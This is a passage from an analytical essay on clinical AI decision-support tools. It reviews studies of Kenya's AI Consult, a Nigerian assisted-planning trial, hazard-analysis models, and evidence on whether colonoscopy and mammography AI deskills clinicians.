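Having the officer write first helps protect against wrong output, because a mistaken alert would have to change a decision they have already made. Mistaken advice at the start of a visit would reach them before they had decided anything. The protection is only partial, because the officer fills in the fields one after another. By the time they enter a diagnosis, the model has already commented on the history and the tests, so only the first field is entirely unassisted.

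The automatic checks deal with a different problem, that people who don't know they have made a mistake have no reason to ask for help. Penda's first version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when the officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits.

The green tick helps keep the software from failing unnoticed. Without it, a screen with no alert could mean either that the note was fine or that the software had stopped working. An early design had no tick, and officers would wait in case an alert was coming. But the tick shows only that the model has replied, and it would still appear if the model became less accurate. It is also unreliable as approval of the care. Physicians who later reviewed the records found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the last check of the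 treatment was green.

Forcing officers to acknowledge red alerts makes the alerts harder to miss. But in the tool's first month, heavy use slowed the software, and red alerts did not reliably appear. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the officer saw them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements. If the alerts never appeared, the officer lost the tool's help without knowing it.

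### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold for red alerts flags more errors but also interrupts officers for trivial reasons, and people who see too many trivial alerts begin to dismiss them all. This *alert fatigue* can make a sensitive system catch fewer errors in practice than a more selective one.

Penda adjusts the threshold by changing the examples in the prompt. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because an officer can hardly choose tests sensibly without them. Missing details in the patient's history initially triggered one too, but Penda relaxed the rule because acting on all those alerts would have required officers to take far longer histories than was practical. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. In testing, acknowledging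 one alert could trigger a new check of a half-written note, which produced another alert.

Physicians who reviewed the visits found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of those that ended with a red alert on the diagnosis and in 35.3% of those that ended with a yellow one. If yellow alerts also interrupted officers, only about a third of the extra interruptions would involve a visit with a diagnostic error. But if yellow alerts remain optional, a busy officer may never open an important one, such as Njeri's alert about the boy's heart. For the choice of tests, physicians found errors in roughly 30% of visits whatever the alert's colour.

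### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the officers at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in *shadow mode*, logging alerts without displaying them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits.

From March, after a month of settling in, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues. In absolute terms, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures imply that officers without it made diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits and treatment errors in roughly 57%. Those rates are uncertain, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly about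 whether it contained an error, but they suggest that the unassisted baseline left plenty of room for improvement.

The software alone did not achieve this. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with one. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how their rate compared with that of their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. This probably helped patients, because most red alerts were sound. But the coaching and comparisons also put officers under some pressure to clear red alerts even when they disagreed with them, which weakens the protection that comes from being free to ignore the tool.

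Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts on the first check of their work. The share of visits with at least one fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in shadow mode it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning. If so, the current baseline was rising, the opposite of deskilling. The comparison with shadow mode rules out some other explanations, such as Penda making the tool more lenient. But the model assigns the red alerts, and officers with the tool were writing longer notes, so part of what they learned may have been how to write notes that avoid those alerts. They were also working with the tool switched on, and might have been less careful without it.

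Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and the tool's advice had not created a new risk in any of them. The tool had failed to suggest a safer course in three cases, one of which involved a woman in early pregnancy who received an unsuitable drug. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

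### A trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, tested patient outcomes more rigorously. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients at all 16 clinics, and 52 of the officers had AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

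Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect, or slight harm.

The two results point in different directions because the groups' patients were split differently between clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and only 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to AI, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how large this effect can be.

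| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is rare | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Clinic where failure is common | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,200 (1.7%) | 41 of 1,200 (3.4%) |

The AI group has a lower failure rate at each clinic but twice the failure rate overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. The trial's adjusted estimate accounts for differences between clinics and between individual officers. It is the better guide here, but it is based on only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. The estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

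### Why this does not prove fail-to-baseline

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and did not find one. Showing that the tool does no harm would take a *non-inferiority* trial, in which researchers state in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate, for instance two extra failures per 1,000 patients, and then check whether the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Agweyu and colleagues set no such margin. They estimated that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to one more. This would have met a margin of two, but a margin chosen after seeing the result is a weak test because anyone can choose one that the result meets.

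Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could pick up ideas from each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. Both flaws make the groups more alike, which makes a benefit harder to show but makes it easier to conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the tool is no worse.

Even a successful non-inferiority trial would not have shown that care falls back to the unassisted baseline when the tool gives wrong advice, because it would average over all visits, and the tool probably did not fail in most of them. Showing that requires a separate analysis of the visits where the advice was wrong.

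The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the tool as safe, as does the paper's abstract. But the paper's discussion says the lack of a difference should not be read as evidence of equivalent safety. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. Reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but such events are too rare to compare in a trial of this size. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

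### What officers did with the advice

As part of the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as plainly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

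The panel judged the officer's decision to follow or disregard the advice justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. At least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that the panel had rated safe and appropriate, so the usual mistake was to disregard good advice. This wastes much of the tool's value, but it doesn't take patients below the baseline, because they get roughly the care that the officer had already planned. Following bad advice does take them below it, but only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained bad advice.

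Earlier evidence about such occasions is less reassuring. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers still had to request advice. The record showed each note before and after the advice. Reviewers considered some of the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these the final note included all or part of that advice. The researchers estimated that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

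Part of that contrast may come from how the reviewers counted. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to object to a mistake already in the officer's note, or had endorsed it. "Following" such advice meant changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant revising the plan. An officer who never changed anything would therefore seem to follow harmful advice and ignore good advice. When the mistake was already in the note, the patient was no worse off than without the tool, although the officer may have felt more confident in the mistake. In other cases, care did fall below the unassisted baseline. In one visit, for example, an officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

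### Two plans for every patient

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, distinguishes these possibilities more clearly. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers to examine a patient and write a complete plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. Each of the 660 patients had an unassisted and an assisted plan from the same worker on the same day. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician examined and treated the patient independently, then rated both plans without being told which one was assisted.

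This design measures counterfactual harm almost directly. Depending on the measure, physicians preferred the unassisted plan for 14% to 26% of patients and the assisted plan only slightly more often. For the rest, they rated the two plans equally good. So the feedback made a fair number of plans worse, even though every worker had written a full plan before seeing the feedback.

Workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians found an error in about 64% of unassisted plans and in almost as many assisted ones. Assisted plans were slightly less likely to omit a necessary drug, but they included more tests of no clinical use.

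One reason is that much of the advice was unhelpful. The model suggested almost four changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's own and 35% would have taken it further away. Workers followed about a third of all the suggestions, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The averages in the paper allow a comparison by type of suggestion:

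| Type of suggestion | Followed, if it moved the plan closer to the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |

Workers could hardly tell good suggestions about tests from bad ones, but they did noticeably better with prescriptions and advice to patients. The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since two competent doctors may treat the same patient differently.

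In one case the model's advice was correct and the plan still got worse. A worker had ordered a malaria test and planned to give antimalarial drugs. The model advised waiting for a positive test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drugs. According to the study's test, the patient did have malaria, so the treatment happened to be right, but the worker's plan no longer included a way to confirm it.

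The Nigerian tool differed from AI Consult in ways that probably matter. It commented on every plan, even when there was no serious problem, so workers had to sort through many more optional changes. They also knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have made them more willing to try a suggestion.

The study raises a doubt about the Kenyan results. Academic physicians who read only the written records of 59 patients found clearly fewer errors in the assisted plans, but the physicians who had examined those patients saw no significant difference. The academics may have been the better judges, as they had more training, and much of the disagreement was about how much patients with high blood pressure would gain from extra treatment. But a language model can improve a note without improving the decision it records. The reductions of 16% and 13% at Penda come from physicians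 who read notes, so some of the apparent improvement could be in the writing.

### What writing first protects

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares ways of dividing work between engineers and AI when searching for hazards in machines such as care robots. The title refers to how an AI's analysis can narrow an engineer's thinking, so that they check the hazards the AI listed and overlook any it missed. In Siddique's illustration, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%.

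| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI and three engineers work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis, AI handles formatting and paperwork | 84% |
| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose plausible values for quantities that nobody has measured, so the table shows what the model implies and is not evidence about real engineers. The formulas are more useful because they show what has to be true for people to do no worse than they would unaided.

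Let $h$ be the share of hazards that the engineer would find alone and $a$ the share that the AI finds. When the AI drafts first, the engineer keeps only a fraction $s$ of their usual ability to spot what the AI missed. The share found is then

$$a + (1-a)\,s\,h,$$

which is at least $h$ only if

$$a \ge \frac{h(1-s)}{1-sh}.$$

Siddique assumes that $s$ falls to about 0.10 through the combined effects of framing, time spent checking the AI's list, self-doubt and a shorter schedule. With $h = 0.85$, the AI must then find about 84% of the hazards by itself. The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its formula yields 84%. An AI that drafts first must therefore be almost as good as the engineer for the arrangement to be safe.

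When the engineer drafts first, the AI can add hazards that the engineer missed. If $g$ is the share of missed hazards that the AI finds and the engineer accepts, the total is

$$h + (1-h)\,g.$$

This can never be less than $h$, but that doesn't prove that writing first is always safe, because the formula assumes that the engineer keeps every correct finding from the first draft and that the draft is as good as it would have been without the AI. Siddique says that time pressure can affect the first draft but leaves this out of the formula.

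Both assumptions are easy to relax. Siddique's values make $g$ about 0.32, so the AI's additions are worth just under five percentage points. If the AI's comments lead the engineer to discard a share $d$ of their correct findings, the arrangement does no worse than the engineer alone only if

$$d\,h \le (1-h)\,g.$$

With these numbers, a small change is enough to remove the benefit. It disappears if $d$ rises above about 5.6%, or if the first draft finds 78% of the hazards instead of 85%, perhaps because the engineer expects the AI to catch the rest or has less time.

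Writing first made sure that a good plan existed, but the Nigerian workers could still discard correct parts of it, and some did, as the deleted malaria test shows. A simple precaution would be to keep the first version visible and ask for a reason before anyone removes a test or treatment from it. The other assumption, about the quality of the first draft, held up better in Kenya, where officers' first attempts triggered fewer red alerts over the weeks.

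Writing first also keeps officers practising the whole job, which matters most when they know the tool is down. An officer who uses AI Consult still takes the history, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment at every visit. Penda also removed no staff or steps to make room for the tool. If the software went down, officers would work as they did before, but without the check. They might still have become less careful about the kinds of mistake the tool usually catches.

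Neither Penda study tested this by switching the tool off for officers who had grown used to it. The control groups show how officers without the tool perform, which is close to the original baseline, but not how the others would perform after losing it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could erode skill, citing a study of colonoscopy. Penda could find out by putting a random group of experienced users into shadow mode for a few weeks, telling them that the alerts are off, and having physicians compare their unassisted work with that of the 2025 control group. A few unannounced hours in shadow mode would also test silent loss, though patients would need some protection while the alerts were hidden, such as a second clinician watching the log for red alerts.

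## Colonoscopy with the AI switched off again

Colonoscopy offers the evidence on lost skill that the Kenyan studies lacked, because some doctors have used AI for months and then worked without it while researchers counted what the doctors found. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

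In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist pushes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back out. The doctor is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer and which the doctor can usually remove on the spot. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the box contains anything worth removing.

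The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Older people and men have more adenomas, so rates are comparable only if the patients are similar.

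Endoscopists know when the software is off, so this is a known loss, and their detection rate with it off directly measures the current baseline $B_t$. If the same doctors' rate from before the AI is on record, subtracting the current rate from it gives $B_0 - B_t$.

### Four centres in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made this comparison at four Polish centres that had introduced detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. The trial made some dates AI days and others non-AI days, and the equipment turned the software on or off automatically. Budzyń and colleagues studied patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening and got whichever setting applied that day.

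The study compared roughly three months before the launch with three months after it, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| | Colonoscopies with an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
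| Afterwards, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). If the AI caused the whole fall, about six in every 100 patients examined without it had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

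The last row of the table shows that doctors using the AI after its launch found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. Data from only the months after the launch would still suggest that the AI helped, because doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients without it. A trial that compares AI-on with AI-off procedures by doctors who already use AI measures the benefit against $B_t$, and if $B_t$ has fallen, the benefit looks larger than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this has inflated the results of earlier trials. Zhou replies that it depends on whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before, which requires checking each trial.

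The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. Any loss therefore seems to have been among less dangerous growths, though the numbers are small.

### Lost skill or something else

Deskilling, the obvious explanation, fits the details poorly because these doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 later procedures (47%) without the AI. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and asks whether they had changed their habits instead.

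Endoscopists who are used to seeing a box around each polyp may scan the screen less actively, and may keep doing so out of habit when the software is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had detection software. Doctors necessarily knew whether the AI was available, so they may also have made less effort on days without it, perhaps because those days had come to feel inferior.

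It makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma whether the doctor lost skill or attention, and $B_t$ is lower either way, but the remedies differ. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, call the change "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The separate records are a good idea. But the Polish doctors already worked without the AI about half the time, and if the study is right, their unassisted detection fell anyway. Practice without the AI may preserve skill but do little for attention.

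Other explanations have nothing to do with AI. Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the launch, from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may find less. But the figures cover only diagnostic procedures, and they rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The doctors may have been doing about as many colonoscopies in total as before, with different patients.

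The differences between the earlier and later patients are a bigger problem. People who had been waiting for a diagnostic appointment could easily have had fewer adenomas than those examined earlier. More of the later patients were men (45% against 38%), which should have raised detection, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The statistical adjustment used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou adds that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect the detection rate considerably.

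A change in patients would lower detection on both AI days and non-AI days, which is roughly what happened. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, software that adds eight points in the average trial should have offset much of the decline on AI days. This argument is suggestive at best, since the software may also have made doctors less attentive while it was on.

The result also depends heavily on one centre. The counts for each centre give these rates:

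| Centre | Before | Afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

All four rates fell, but the two that started highest fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. Dropping the centre with the largest fall after seeing the results is a little unfair, but a robust finding would have remained statistically significant without it.

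So the Polish study is decent evidence that unassisted detection fell but weak evidence that the AI caused the fall. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies done by thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. The endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

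The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Norway's registry uses this measure in place of the adenoma detection rate because it doesn't require a laboratory report.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
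| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

With the AI, the inexperienced doctors clearly found more (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced doctors did not. After the AI was switched off, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced.

The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain, at 36.3% against 31.9% originally, mainly because the four who had always found more did most of the procedures in the last phase. The other three, who had the lowest rates at the outset, did only 14, 17 and 25. If each doctor counts for as much in the last phase as in the first, the average is about 30.1%, slightly below the starting point. The odds ratio of 1.03 shows almost no change because it comes from a model that allows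 for differences between doctors.

A finding of no significant change does not rule out a substantial loss. For the inexperienced group, the lower limit of the interval is an odds ratio of 0.79. A rate of 31.9% corresponds to odds of 0.468, and multiplying by 0.79 gives 0.370, or a rate of 27.0%. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 4.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.7. For the experienced group, the same calculation gives a range from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.4. These intervals exclude an effect as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the Polish interval extends to 0.89, so a moderate loss would be consistent with both studies. Pedersen and colleagues planned the trial to detect a five-point improvement from the AI, so, like the Kenyan trial, it was not a non-inferiority trial.

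The trial could also have missed a loss like the one in Poland. It ignored polyps under 5 mm, and if the Polish doctors mainly missed less dangerous adenomas, many of those may have been that small. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and some disliked its sound signal, so they had little reason to become dependent on it.

The inexperienced doctors' baseline would probably have risen even without the AI. They did their last-phase procedures an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and most trainees would expect to improve in that time. If they would have reached 35% without ever using the AI, a return to 32% is a loss, even though it looks like no change. Pedersen and colleagues mention this problem, but only a group of similar trainees who never had the AI could resolve it.

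The problem is worse for doctors who learn with AI from the start, because they have no original baseline. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial on a US study, which warns that trainees could lean on the software in a way that hides gaps in their skill until it is taken away. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few people, the difference could be due to the individuals rather than their training.

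### Three years in Japan

Pedersen and colleagues explain why their result might differ from the Polish one, and their explanation is somewhat more credible because Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore be an effect of current use that fades once doctors stop using AI.

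That would predict a loss in Japan too, where doctors also switched between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had the AI, and the centre divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group of doctors with a *cumulative sum*, a running total of how far results are above or below a target, in which a gradual decline shows up as a change of slope.

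They found no decline in unassisted work. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. Perhaps three years of learning hid an early dip, or perhaps the effect in Poland came from the patients after all. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) concedes that, because the same doctors used both kinds of room throughout, the direct effect of the AI is hard to separate from skill they picked up from it.

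In the letter that prompted the reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and 16 in the rooms with it, though the groups were the same size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it also means that the matching did not make the two groups equivalent.

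An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the Japanese results reassuring but notes that the study excluded beginners and that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced doctors; all 19 were highly experienced. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026), describes the Polish study as the only direct evidence its search found on unassisted skill after AI use, overlooking the Norwegian and Japanese studies.

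### The largest study has no unassisted rate

The US Veterans Health Administration ran by far the largest study. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received AI devices and 97 that continued without them. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities that received the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

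This comparison avoids the problem that Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials, because the control facilities had no devices that could have changed their doctors' habits. Detection still improved at the facilities with AI, so a fall in unassisted performance can't fully explain why AI does well in trials. The control group also accounts for seasons and policy changes, which the Polish study could not do.

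But the study does not measure $B_t$, because the researchers had no record of which procedures used the AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026). In a survey of 124 participating endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. Suppose the AI was off in a fifth of all procedures, and that detection in those fell by six points, as in Poland. The overall rate would drop by only 1.2 points, which a gain from the AI in the other procedures could easily outweigh. Dominitz and colleagues write that possible deskilling "remains undetermined". A quarter of the surveyed doctors worried about relying on the software too much.

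The four designs measured different things:

| Study | How the AI was in use | Unassisted detection |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On some days, off on others, for three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | On for one phase, then gone | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues | In half of the rooms, for three years | No decline |
| Dominitz and colleagues | Available at some facilities, use not recorded | Unknown |

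My rough weighting should not simply count the studies for and against. Only the Polish result shows a loss, and it is the most vulnerable to a change in the mix of patients. The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a loss of five points, and the Japanese trial took place at a single centre.

### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the AI, in random order. But a crossover works best when the effect of the first period has worn off before the second begins, and deskilling does not wear off at once.

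A safer design would randomise doctors, or whole centres, to a year with or without the AI, and then switch it off for everyone. Both groups would have their detection rates on record from before the trial, and both would go through the same seasons and policy changes. The difference between them after the switch-off would be the loss the AI caused. Trainees in the group without AI would also show how much the other trainees would have learned without it.

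A detection rate that is low just after the switch-off but recovers within a month suggests a habit, while one that stays low suggests a lost skill. To test whether current use is the problem, the trial could have some of the doctors with AI work without it on randomly chosen days throughout the year, and compare their detection rate on those days with the control group's.

Researchers should count adenomas by size, count the flatter growths called serrated lesions, which are easy to miss, and measure the time spent inspecting the bowel. They could also record unassisted procedures on video and run the software on the recordings afterwards, much as Penda did in shadow mode. This would separate failures of attention, where a polyp appeared on the screen but the doctor didn't notice it, from failures of technique, where the doctor never brought the polyp into view.

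The trial would have to be large. To show that unassisted detection falls by no more than a margin $m$, with the usual 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success if there is truly no loss, each group needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

unassisted colonoscopies, where $p$ is the detection rate. With $p = 0.284$ and a margin of three points, $n$ is about 3,500. A margin of one point needs nine times as many. Both figures are minimums, because procedures by the same doctor resemble each other and so carry less information than the formula assumes.

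Switching the AI off for a while would be easier to justify than it may seem. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation on using it, because the evidence on long-term outcomes such as cancer deaths is so uncertain. According to Calafiore, a large European trial now under way should help reduce that uncertainty. The Veterans Health Administration does about 240,000 colonoscopies a year and has its doctors' detection rates from before the AI, so it could run the switch-off part of the trial with a small share of its patients. However, it has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will have no group of doctors who have never used them.

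## Breast screening, from an added check to one reader fewer

Detection software for colonoscopy doesn't change how many doctors do the examination. In breast screening, where healthy women have regular X-rays called mammograms, software has been used in two ways. American radiologists used it as an extra check after their own reading. In a large Swedish trial, it determined whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram. The Swedish approach saved a lot of work, but a screening programme that gives up the spare radiologists may not be able to return to having two read every mammogram.

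### A check that looked as if it could only help

In mammography, *computer-aided detection* (CAD) marks suspicious areas of the image. The FDA approved the first system, ImageChecker, in June 1998. According to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, ImageChecker draws attention to these areas after the radiologist has completed the initial reading.

The FDA (1998) estimated that radiologists found about 80 of every 100 cancers and overlooked visible signs of roughly half of the other 20. In studies of ImageChecker, the software's marks raised the number found to almost 88. In the earlier formula for a person who drafts first, $h + (1-h)g$, this means $h = 0.80$ and $g \approx 0.40$. If the software marked nothing useful, the radiologist would still have the reading they had just finished, so 80 seemed to be the minimum.

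Computer-aided detection (CAD) spread quickly after Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

Seven of 43 facilities in three US states adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that radiologists caught, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

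Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

The study also compared 107 radiologists' readings with CAD against their own readings without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At face value, they fell below their unassisted baseline by about six cancers in every 100. But the interval nearly reaches 1, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about a subgroup result. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate. They may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms.

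An extra check could still do harm if radiologists relied on it. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to flag certain visible growths when the software had not marked them. A radiologist who expects marks may also search less carefully the first time. The approval statement places the marks after the initial reading but does not mention recording that reading, so a radiologist could drop a first suspicion and leave no record of it.

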